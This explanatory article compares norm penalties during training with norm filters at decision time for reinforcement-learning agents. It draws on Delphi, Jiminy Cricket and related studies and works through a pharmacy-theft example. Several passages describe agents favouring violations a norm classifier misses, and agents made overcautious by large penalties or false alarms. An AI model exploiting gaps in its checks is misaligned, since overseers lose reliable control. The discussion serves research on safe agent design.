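# Norm penalties in training and norm filters at decision time for acting agents

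## What is a norm model, and where can it enter an agent's decisions?

A norm model is a classifier trained to judge whether an action breaks a social or moral norm. Given a short description such as "take the wallet from the drawer", it returns a number for how likely people are to consider the action wrong. Researchers connect norm models to agents, which are programs that act to achieve a goal, hoping that the agents will achieve it without robbing or hurting anyone. A norm model can be connected to an agent at several points, and the choice affects both what the agent does and what it learns.

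People often give agents goals that leave out norms. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labeled the morally relevant events in the source code of 25 Infocom text adventure games. In expert walkthroughs of these games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. Training an agent on points alone does not discourage such actions.

### Agents, rewards and action values

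In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent picks an action in its current situation and receives a number, the reward, according to a rule written by the task's designer. The agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run of the task, called an episode.

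Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) give the example of a post office robot in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. The robot earns reward for each form it stamps but none for helping a customer. The paper therefore separates the task reward from a second reward that depends on how a classifier rates the action. This lets the task's designer focus on stamping forms while someone else handles manners.

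Walking to the next room earns the robot nothing either. If unstamped forms are lying there, though, walking is still worth something, and the action value expresses how much. Written $Q(s,a)$, it is the total future reward the agent expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When each action leads to one known situation $s'$ and the agent chooses the best action from there on, the values obey a simple rule:

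$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and the second term is the value of the best action available next. Designers often multiply it by a discount factor a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Without discounting, ten points at the end of an episode are worth as much as ten points now.

Some agents learn a value for each action, then choose the action with the highest value or give higher-valued actions a higher probability. Others, such as those of Al Nahian and colleagues, learn the probabilities directly. Either way, the agent has one number for each available action before it chooses. A norm model can act at that point, or earlier, on the rewards from which the agent learns those numbers.

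### From a description to a verdict

Most norm models need words, which is one reason so much of the research uses text games: the actions arrive already described. Hendrycks and colleagues put "I" in front of the agent's command, a full stop behind it, and passed the resulting sentence to a language model that they had trained on everyday moral judgments. The output is a score, $f(s,a)$. A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a verdict:

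$$v(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } f(s,a) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A verdict of 1 means that the norm model flags the action. The threshold discards information, since an action just over it gets the same verdict as a murder. Hendrycks and colleagues still found the verdict more useful than the raw score, because small, unreliable differences in the score disrupted the agent's learning.

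Designers choose how much of the situation to include in the description. The classifier in Jiminy Cricket scores the command alone, while *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains its classifier on the scene together with the action. The scene matters because "take the medicine" is theft only if the agent hasn't paid, which a classifier can't determine from the command alone.

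A norm model can make two kinds of error: misses, where it fails to flag a violation, and false alarms, where it flags a harmless action. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action reduces misses but increases false alarms. Mujtaba and colleagues focus on recall, the share of real violations that a classifier catches, because the agent may go on to commit a violation that the classifier misses. Their classifiers average 89.6% recall, though this varies considerably between types of violation, such as killing and spying. They were tested on games they had not trained on, but from the same collection as the training games.

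### Delphi, and how often it errs

Delphi is a large norm model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The researchers started with UNICORN, a version of an 11-billion-parameter Google language model that a team including some of them had already trained further on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers. Most of these came from an existing dataset of everyday situations, and the rest came from three smaller datasets.

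Each training example pairs a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with a judgment made up of a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's bad". Training adjusts the model's parameters until the model is likely to give the crowdworkers' answer. Jiang and colleagues reduce the three labels to two by merging "good" with "discretionary", arguing that the border between them is often unclear. This leaves a yes-or-no judgment of whether the action is bad, which is close to what an agent's designer needs.

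Delphi handles context well. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context in this way. When the added context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's shifted in the same direction every time, but by the same amount in only 74.5% of cases.

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers agree with the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest of the general-purpose models tested without worked examples, reached 79.5%. Delphi therefore disagrees with the crowdworkers on roughly one description in fourteen. That error rate combines misses and false alarms, which an agent's designer would want to know separately, and it was measured on situations that resemble the training data.

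Delphi is less reliable outside that data. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities and asked Delphi whether each group has each right. It failed on 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often for poor and homeless people and for people from regions in conflict. It also calls eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there would find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues note that unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", can lead it to make mistakes that people rarely make.

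Delphi's public demo drew more than four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the earlier account of the project. The team later had people correct the answers to about 78,000 of these queries and added the corrections to the training data for an improved version, Delphi+. Failures on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, so correcting mistakes that users have found evidently helps but doesn't eliminate them all.

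*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to the project, points out a separate problem that greater accuracy would not solve. Even a model that fits its data well can only be expected to reproduce the answers of the population that supplied them. Jiang and colleagues largely grant this. They present Delphi as a description of what some people judge, and those people are mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States. An agent that followed Delphi perfectly would therefore be following the norms of that group.

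Even the 92.8% is only a loose guide to how well the norm model would judge an agent's actions. Crowdworkers and dataset compilers chose the descriptions in the test set, but in use, the agent's own choices of action determine which descriptions the model has to judge.

### Three switches

It helps to picture the norm model wired to an agent through three switches, each of which can be on or off.

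With the first switch on, the verdict changes the reward during training. The agent learns from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where the amount subtracted is the norm penalty and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, sets its size relative to the task reward. In one experiment Hendrycks and colleagues subtract 0.5 whenever the agent does something flagged. The agent remains free to do it, and pays.

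The second switch puts the verdict into the choice of action while the agent is still learning. The reward stays as it was. Before the agent picks, the norm filter blocks the flagged actions or marks them down, for instance by comparing

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - B\, v(s,a)$$

in place of the plain action values. Hendrycks and colleagues set the deduction $B$ to 10, which they describe as large enough to amount to a ban. The two formulas look alike, and it is easy to read one as the other. The penalty alters what the agent learns from, whereas the deduction $B$ alters a comparison between actions at the moment of choice.

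The third switch does the same thing after deployment, when training is over and the policy no longer changes. A deduction works here too, but Mujtaba and colleagues blend probabilities instead:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{norm}}(a)$$

The first probability comes from the trained agent and the second from the classifiers, which give higher probability to actions they rate as harmless. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent acts as it learned to, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the classifiers determine the choice. Intermediate values filter actions without banning any outright, so the agent can still take a flagged action if it assigns that action a high enough value.

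Three switches allow eight settings. Four arrangements cover the ones that people would deliberately deploy with a norm model involved:

| Arrangement | Norm model in the training reward | Norm model in action choice during training | Norm model in action choice after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | on | off | off |
| Filter only after deployment | off | off | on |
| Filter throughout | off | on | on |
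| Penalty plus filter | on | on or off | on |

With all three switches off, the agent is an ordinary one, trained and run without a norm model. The two settings still missing from the table use a filter during training and remove it afterwards, once the agent has adapted to it.

Nearly all direct comparisons between these arrangements come from text games and small agents that pick from a list of possible actions. The differences may not carry over to much larger systems that write their own plans in free text.

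The terms used in the literature don't match the table's categories. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) traces "reward shaping" to a 1999 method by Ng and colleagues that adds feedback to the reward to speed up learning. It traces "policy shaping" to a 2013 method by Griffith and colleagues, in which the agent learns the feedback as a second policy and combines the two policies when it decides. Al Nahian and colleagues use "policy shaping" for a classifier that reranks the agent's options at every step during training. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for a deduction from the action values that applies both during training and when they measure the agent's behavior. Mujtaba and colleagues use it for a filter that they add to an already trained agent. They distinguish this from the policy shaping of Hendrycks and colleagues, which they class as a training-time method.

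A result for "policy shaping" may therefore concern an agent that trained without a norm model or one that used a norm model for every action. The term "penalty" is also ambiguous. Mujtaba and colleagues compare their method with an earlier agent that subtracts a "harm penalty" from its action values, which makes the penalty a filter as the table defines it.

Delphi's use in text-game agents fits none of the rows neatly. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues used this model of common-sense morality to train a small generator of candidate actions, so that the generator would propose harmful actions less often. The effect resembles a filter applied one step earlier, except that a learned imitation of the norm model does the filtering.

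### An errand for medicine

We can work out by hand what each arrangement does in a small made-up case. Someone sends an agent to a pharmacy for medicine. The agent can queue and pay, which earns a reward of 6 and ends the errand, or enter the back room for no immediate reward. In the back room it can take the medicine for a reward of 10 or leave empty-handed for 0, and either choice ends the errand. Rewards are not discounted.

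| Where the agent is | Action | Reward | What happens next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | Queue and pay | 6 | The errand ends | Passes |
| At the counter | Enter the back room | 0 | The agent is in the back room | Passes |
| In the back room | Take the medicine | 10 | The errand ends | Flagged |
| In the back room | Leave | 0 | The errand ends | Passes |

The task reward favors theft because queueing takes time, paying costs money, and the designer forgot to penalize stealing. The norm model flags only "take the medicine". A classifier given the words "enter the back room" might well pass them, even though customers arguably shouldn't be there, since the agent hasn't stolen anything at that point.

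All four arrangements can run this errand with the same norm model, but they can differ in three ways. The first is whether the policy internalizes the norm, so that it avoids the theft without a norm model being consulted when the agent acts. The filter-off test, which runs the trained agent without its filter, checks this directly. The second is how much of the good behavior remains if the operator removes the norm model or replaces it with one that reflects other people's norms. The third is whether the arrangement makes the search for reward favor actions that the norm model wrongly passes.

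## How does a norm penalty put the norm into the policy, and how far?

Suppose the pharmacy agent trains with only the first switch on, so it learns from the penalized reward $r - \lambda v$. The only row of the errand that changes is taking the medicine, the only flagged action, which now has a reward of $10-\lambda$ instead of 10.

### How the penalty travels back

With a large enough penalty, the agent also learns to stay out of the back room, because the value of entering depends on the best action inside:

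$$Q(\text{counter},\text{enter}) = 0 + \max(10-\lambda,\;0)$$

The norm model flags only the theft, but the penalty for the theft also lowers the value of walking towards it. If a corridor led to the back room, the value of entering the corridor would fall by the same amount. A norm model therefore doesn't need to detect the steps that lead to a crime, as long as it detects the crime itself.

A norm penalty enters a learning agent's value estimates through repetition. The agents that Al Nahian and colleagues trained contain a critic, a network that estimates action values. After each action, the training procedure compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the estimate for the next action, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. When the agent first steals the medicine, only the estimate for taking it changes. The estimate for entering the back room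 changes on a later visit, when the sum includes the updated estimate for theft.

With a norm penalty, the agent has to steal during training, usually many times, before it learns not to. This is harmless in a text game but could do harm in a real pharmacy. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, notes that some researchers also require ethical behavior during training, which makes the problem one of safe reinforcement learning. A penalty alone doesn't meet that requirement. But what the agent learns is stored in the trained network's parameters, so it will still queue rather than steal after the operator switches the norm model off.

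### A fixed penalty is a price

How large does $\lambda$ have to be? The errand is small enough to solve for any value.

| $\lambda$ | Value of entering the back room | Value of queueing | Best choice at the counter | Best choice inside the back room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Enter | Steal |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Enter | Steal |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie | Steal |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Queue | Steal |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | Queue | Leave |

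The agent switches from stealing to queueing at $\lambda = 4$, because theft is worth 4 more than queueing before the penalty. With $\lambda = 3$ it still steals and accepts the penalty. A fixed penalty deters theft only if it is larger than the gain from stealing instead of queueing. If the medicine became worth 20, an agent retrained with $\lambda = 5$ would steal again, since stealing would yield 15 and queueing 6.

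With $\lambda = 5$, the agent queues because the counter offers something better than theft. If the same agent starts in the back room, where the only alternative is to leave with nothing, it takes the medicine, because theft still yields 5 after the penalty and leaving yields 0 (last column). The agent has internalized the norm only at the counter. To prevent theft everywhere, a penalty must exceed the gain from theft in every situation the agent might end up in, including those off its usual route.

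*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the general version of this calculation. An "ethical embedding" weights task reward and moral reward so that every optimal policy is also optimal by the moral measure. An algorithm can find the smallest weight on the moral reward that does this, which is just over 4 for an agent that starts at the counter. The guarantee covers agents that learn a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. The calculation also takes the environment's rules and rewards as given. That assumption is reasonable for a two-room pharmacy but not for an agent that browses the web.

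A designer who doesn't know the largest possible gain might choose a very large $\lambda$. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for reinforcement learning under safety limits, warns that large penalties can make learning updates noisier and agents overly cautious. False alarms can cause this excess caution. Suppose the norm model wrongly flags "queue and pay" as well. With $\lambda = 5$, theft is worth 5 and queueing 1, so the agent steals. With $\lambda = 12$, theft is worth −2 and queueing −6, so the best plan is to walk into the back room and out again, which harms nobody but gets no medicine.

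Al Nahian and colleagues had the opposite problem, a norm signal that was too weak. They multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score instead of subtracting a penalty. In their post office game, an agent that helps a customer loses the reward for one form, and the agents trained on multiplied rewards learned to help almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost form. The cause may instead be the multiplication, since an action with no task reward earns zero however high the classifier scores it.

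### An addition to the reward that changes nothing

Subtracting something from the reward doesn't necessarily change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied additions to the reward that help an agent learn without changing what it should end up doing. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

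$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, equal to 1 in the errand. This is potential-based reward shaping.

Suppose the designer dislikes the back room and gives it a potential of −5, with 0 for the counter and for the end of the errand. Entering the room now reduces the agent's reward by 5. Taking the medicine ends the errand, which raises the potential from −5 to 0, so the reward for that step is 10 + 5 = 15. The agent has regained the 5 it lost, so the theft still yields 10 in total, more than queueing. On any route, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the start and the end, which are the same for all routes.

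Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same learning updates as one that instead starts with different action-value estimates. The designer's dislike of the back room therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates, which experience can correct.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any addition to the reward that lacks this form may change which policy is best. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such additions. A norm penalty is an addition of this kind, meant to change which policy is best. The agent never gets back the $\lambda$ it loses for the theft, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes queueing the best policy.

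### A limit in place of a price

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, objects that a fixed penalty softens a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. It grants that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough as a baseline. The alternative is to state the requirement directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

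Here $J_R$ is the expected task reward per episode under policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected number of flagged actions per episode, and $d$ is the number the designer will tolerate.

The usual way to solve this brings the penalty weight back. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trains the policy to maximize

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

for the current $\lambda$, while raising $\lambda$ more slowly until the limit holds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lowers the weight when the agent does better than its target. The designer chooses $d$, and the training procedure works out the price.

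Suppose the designer of the errand allows at most one theft in ten errands, so $d = 0.1$. If a share $p$ of errands ends in theft, the average reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$. This grows with $p$, so the best permitted policy steals one time in ten and earns 6.4. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With $\lambda$ below 4 the agent always steals, with $\lambda$ above 4 it never does, and at exactly 4 every mixture is equally good. If $\lambda$ moves above and below 4 and the agent keeps switching to the best policy for the current $\lambda$, it will alternate between periods of stealing and periods of queuing.

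The constraint therefore permits theft up to a quota. It doesn't restrict how the thefts are distributed among victims, so the agent could rob one pharmacy on every visit and never rob nine others.

In theory, setting $d = 0$ removes the quota, because a count of violations can't be negative and so averages zero only if none occur. In practice, the learning algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that neither the adjustable penalty nor a rival method called constrained policy optimization guarantees that any single run is safe. Approximation and sampling errors can also push the average over the limit. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that checking the result afterwards can't establish a violation probability of exactly zero either, because the number of observations is finite.

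Developers have applied the constrained version to language models too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which learns a cost model from people's labels of harmful answers and limits the average cost over all prompts. Many harmless answers can therefore offset a few harmful ones. Later methods replaced the limit on the average with stricter ones, such as a limit that must hold with high confidence.

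An adjustable penalty still improves on a badly chosen fixed one. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a learned simulation, uses an adjustable penalty because ordinary reward shaping can favor high-reward runs even when they exceed the safety budget. The pharmacy thief with $\lambda = 3$ is an example.

### Judging after the fact

An advantage of penalties over filters is that the norm model can see what an action led to before judging it. A filter has to judge the action before the agent carries it out, while a penalty only has to arrive before the next learning update. For example, "Hand the customer the bottle" reads the same whether the bottle holds cough syrup or somebody else's heart medication, but the results of the two actions read differently.

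*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses this freedom. A vision–language model scores an image of the scene after the agent has acted. The agent itself acts only on a list of numbers describing its surroundings, so the scorer can use information that the policy lacks. The subtitle describes the result as "safety gains without anticipation", so the scores shouldn't be mistaken for early warnings.

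Agents that use software tools can be judged after the whole run is over. *RUBAS* (2026) trains such agents on scores for complete runs, covering the choice of tools, the inputs given to them, the final response and how helpful the agent was. A scorer that sees the whole run can detect when several steps, each harmless on its own, add up to a theft. But a single score for a run doesn't identify which step caused the harm, so the agent needs more experience to learn which step to drop.

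*RLHS* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for delaying ratings of an AI system's answers. People who rate an answer immediately are rating the outcome they expect, and the answer itself may have shaped that expectation. The paper shows that letting raters see the consequences, even simulated ones, generally reduces misalignment. It studies whether users are well served, not whether anyone broke a norm, but a norm model that reads only a description of the intended action similarly judges it without seeing its consequences.

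### Does the norm carry over to situations never penalized?

A penalty acts only on what the agent did during training. *Position* notes more generally that a requirement met on training data may fail on unseen examples, whether a penalty or a constraint enforced it. An agent that stored its action values in a table would have no learned values for the pharmacy next door. A neural network would assign values there based on learned similarities to its training situations, which the designer doesn't choose.

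Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They trained it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

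The norm was "do not defect against an opponent who previously cooperated". One group of agents received only a penalty of 3 for breaking it. Another received the game's points minus the same penalty, which is the penalized reward with $\lambda = 3$. On any single move, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so the penalty is three times the gain. A third group received the two players' combined points, a utilitarian reward.

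An agent rewarded only for its own points learned to defect almost always against an opponent that copied the agent's last move. Adding a penalty for defecting against a cooperator taught agents not to do so, but it left their other behavior unchanged, and they still defected about half the time overall.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, in four other games with different payoffs and new names for the two actions. Agents trained on the penalty alone almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. They did defect against defectors, so they hadn't just learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents trained on points minus the penalty followed the norm less well. This matters for acting agents because they normally have a task to do, so their training will have to balance the norm penalty against a task reward.

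The utilitarian agents were rewarded for the players' total score, but in other games they nearly always cooperated, even in one where mutual defection gives the players 8 points between them and mutual cooperation only 2. In the training game, cooperating also maximizes the total, so training did not favor learning to maximize the total over learning to cooperate.

Even the agents that did well had partly learned surface features of the task. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original action names, the agents kept picking the familiar word, so the selfish agents appeared moral and the morally trained ones did worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish agents look more cooperative than the morally trained ones. In a version about cleaning a shared flat, which gave no payoffs, the agents chose more randomly, though the morally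 trained ones still leaned towards cooperation.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to establish generalization. The failures with swapped names and reversed tables support that criticism. The experiment shows that a small model trained with a norm penalty can still follow the norm when the payoffs change, but it gives little reason to expect the same when the setting changes.

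### When a learned model supplies the verdict

Tennant and colleagues wrote their moral rewards by hand, using a rule that checks the opponent's last move and so has neither misses nor false alarms. A trained classifier has both, and an agent penalized according to its output learns these errors along with the norm. The agent may even come to favor the violations that the classifier misses, since they go unpenalized.

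Al Nahian and colleagues found that the classifier's errors affected the policy. In one of their games, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or by a shorter, violent route. They had crowdworkers describe each action in three ways and trained agents separately on each set of descriptions, keeping the game and its actions the same. Agents trained on two of the sets strongly preferred peaceful actions. In the third set, the classifier got some descriptions backwards, and the agents learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

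Raters can also teach a norm the designer didn't intend. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained a driving agent on a reward model learned from human feedback to make it utilitarian. The raters rewarded what looked heroic rather than what produced the best outcome. The agent's measured utility kept falling after the learned reward leveled off, and accuracy recovered when the researchers supervised the agent directly.

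In 2026, researchers training language model agents mostly use another language model as the judge rather than a dedicated norm classifier such as Delphi. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of complete runs by tool-using agents, including the agents' written reasoning. During one training run, the judge chose the first of the pair about 60% of the time. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring either kind of behavior on average, but the bias still adds noise to the verdicts.

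*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the work of Tennant and colleagues. Singh trained three larger models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, the reward was the game's points plus half the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the agent's moral reasoning. Singh then tested the models on 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing, each with four choices rated for harm, deception and similar faults.

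| Average fault score (lower is better) | Gemma, 27 billion | Gemma, 9 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the game | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Points only | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Points plus hand-written moral reward | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Points plus judge's score | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

In the largest model, the judge's score did slightly better than the hand-written reward. In the 9-billion-parameter model, both moral rewards undid some of the damage from training on points, but left the model worse than before it had played. With only 30 stories, such small differences are weak evidence. The largest model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about right and wrong also fell from 78.0% to 66.5% under either moral reward. Singh didn't check the judge against human moral judgments, so higher scores might partly reflect the judge's biases.

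*NormGym* (2026) uses labels from a simulated environment with known norms instead of learned verdicts. In one of its training tasks, the model earns 1 for a compliant action that is as fast as possible and 0 for anything else, so it can't trade a violation for more reward. However, a slow but compliant action earns the same as a violation, and the method works only where someone has already written the norms into the environment.

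## How does a norm filter change what an agent does without changing its policy?

A norm filter checks the actions a trained policy proposes and changes which of them the agent carries out, leaving the policy itself unchanged. If an operator adds a filter to the pharmacy agent that learned to steal medicine, the agent will stop stealing even though none of its learned parameters have changed. Whether it still completes its errand depends on whether it learned its action values with the filter or without it.

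### Three ways to filter a choice

A hard mask sets the probability of every flagged action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(1-v(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,\big(1-v(s,b)\big)}$$

Game-playing programs use masks to rule out illegal moves, such as walking into a wall. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with probability 0.25. Masking the third changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, so an action that was twice as likely as another before masking is still twice as likely afterwards.

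A fixed deduction instead lowers the value of each flagged action by $B$, so that $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-B\,v(s,a)$. An agent that always picks the highest value will still take a flagged action if it is worth over $B$ more than the best unflagged one. The agents of Hendrycks and colleagues choose at random instead, with probabilities given by a formula called the softmax:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q'(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q'(s,b)}}$$

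For such an agent, a deduction of 10 divides the odds of a flagged action by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the flagged action and its alternative have equal value before the deduction, the agent almost never takes the flagged one. But in the pharmacy's back room, theft is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, so the deduction only makes them equal and the agent steals half the time.

The third form is the weighted mixture, $(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{norm}}(a)$. Mujtaba and colleagues compute the first term as a softmax of the action values and the second as a softmax of the classifier's negated scores, so the actions least likely to be violations get the highest probability under the norm model. If theft has a probability of 0.9 under the agent's policy and 0.05 under the norm model, the mixture at $\alpha=0.5$ gives it 0.475. The mixture is never below $(1-\alpha)$ times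 the agent's own probability. At $\alpha=0.5$, an agent that is certain to steal will still steal at least half the time, however low the norm model's probability for theft.

Adding classifiers can weaken the mixture further, because Mujtaba and colleagues average their probabilities with equal weights. Suppose a classifier for stealing gives theft a probability of 0.05, while nine others, for killing, spying and so on, give both theft and leaving 0.5. The average for theft is 0.455, which barely discourages it. Mujtaba and colleagues mostly used one classifier at a time, which avoids the problem.

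The table compares the three forms for a softmax agent in the back room, with a norm model that assigns 0.05 to theft and 0.95 to leaving.

| Filter | Chance of theft | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| Hard mask | 0% | 100% |
| Deduction of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Deduction of 20 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 14.5% | 85.5% |

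Only the mask works without the designer knowing how much the agent could gain from theft. With a deduction, as with a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess the largest possible gain in advance.

### What the threshold trades

Masks and deductions depend on a yes-or-no verdict, so the designer must choose the threshold $\tau$. Hendrycks and colleagues generated 100 candidate actions at each step of the expert walkthroughs and set the threshold at 0.39, where their norm model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless actions.

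A filter with a 10% false alarm rate can block many harmless plans. If a task needs ten particular harmless actions and the errors are independent, the filter allows all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The real loss may be smaller, since an agent can often find another command with the same effect. Raising the threshold would allow more harmless plans but also more violations. How many violations it would add for each extra harmless plan depends on how well the scores separate immoral actions from harmless ones. In Jiminy Cricket, an immoral action chosen at random scored higher than a harmless one only 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

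Violations are also rare, so most alarms are false. Mujtaba and colleagues' data contain nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones for killing, and similar numbers for trespassing. Here, a norm model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions would flag about 90 real violations and 2,000 harmless actions for each norm. A designer who prioritizes recall, as Mujtaba and colleagues do, accepts many needless interventions to miss fewer violations.

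Removing the threshold doesn't avoid the trade-off. When Hendrycks and colleagues deducted ten times the raw score instead of a fixed 10, progress through the games fell from 3.64% to 3.08%, and the average immorality score, which adds up the severity of the immoral actions in an episode, rose from 1.90 to 2.42.

Robotics researchers also have to choose how strict to make a filter. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes how a conservative filter overrides a competent policy too often, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy get so close to danger that the filter has to intervene abruptly. The paper proposes adjusting the filter's strictness to how far the policy can be trusted on the current input. Within the conditions that the robot's designers planned for, every strictness setting is safe, so relaxing the filter does not make the robot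 unsafe. A norm model has no such guarantee, because raising its threshold can let through more violations under any conditions.

### When the norm model flags everything

Sometimes the norm model flags every available action, and the three forms then behave very differently.

If the filter masks every action, the formula for the mask becomes zero divided by zero. Programs usually avoid this by replacing the policy's raw score for each masked action with a large negative number before applying the softmax. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example. If every action gets the same number, every action becomes equally likely, so an agent whose only options are an insult and a murder would choose each with probability one half.

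When the classifier labels every available action as wrong, a fixed deduction lowers all their values by the same amount. This changes neither their order nor the softmax probabilities, so the agent acts as if it had no filter. The mixture works best in this case because it uses the classifier's scores rather than its yes-or-no labels, so it can still give an insult a higher probability than a murder.

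Hendrycks and colleagues also gave their filter perfect verdicts, taken from the labels in the games' source code. The agents still had an average immorality score of 0.13 per episode, which the paper attributes to situations where the underlying agent could not avoid acting immorally. Those agents choose from commands that a language model suggests, so there may have been harmless commands that the model never suggested.

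Robotics researchers give the filter a fallback for such cases. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for an action that a learned safety critic approves and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, a separate fallback policy takes over. A norm filter could fall back on stopping and asking a person. But stopping can also break a norm, for example if a care robot freezes as a patient falls.

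### A filter added after training

Now suppose that the pharmacy agent trained on the task reward alone, and its operator adds a hard mask afterwards. The agent learned this value for entering the back room:

$$Q(\text{counter},\text{enter})=0+\max(10,\;0)=10$$

Queueing is worth 6, so the agent enters. The filter allows this because the norm model flags only the action "take the medicine". Inside, the filter blocks the theft, so the agent leaves with 0. It has followed the norm but failed the errand, although it could have queued and earned 6.

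The norm model and the learning algorithm both worked correctly here. The value of 10 is correct for an agent that is free to steal when it gets there. It became wrong when the operator added the filter, because the action values are based on a future without one. If leaving led back to the counter instead of ending the errand, the agent would enter again and repeat the loop until someone stopped it.

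A mixture with $\alpha=0.5$ does no better. If the norm model gives entering and queueing 0.5 each because both are harmless, the agent queues on 26% of errands, steals on 39% and leaves with nothing on 35%.

A stricter norm model that flagged entering the back room as trespassing would have solved the problem by accident, because the filter would have stopped the agent at the counter, where it could still queue. A filter fails when it intervenes only after the agent can no longer take the good alternative.

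*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to prove that adding a filter after training doesn't guarantee the best safe policy. Without the filter, the agent takes a path through an unsafe state and earns 3. With the filter, it starts along the same path, has to turn off just before the unsafe state, and earns 1. It could have earned 2 by taking a safe path at an earlier fork.

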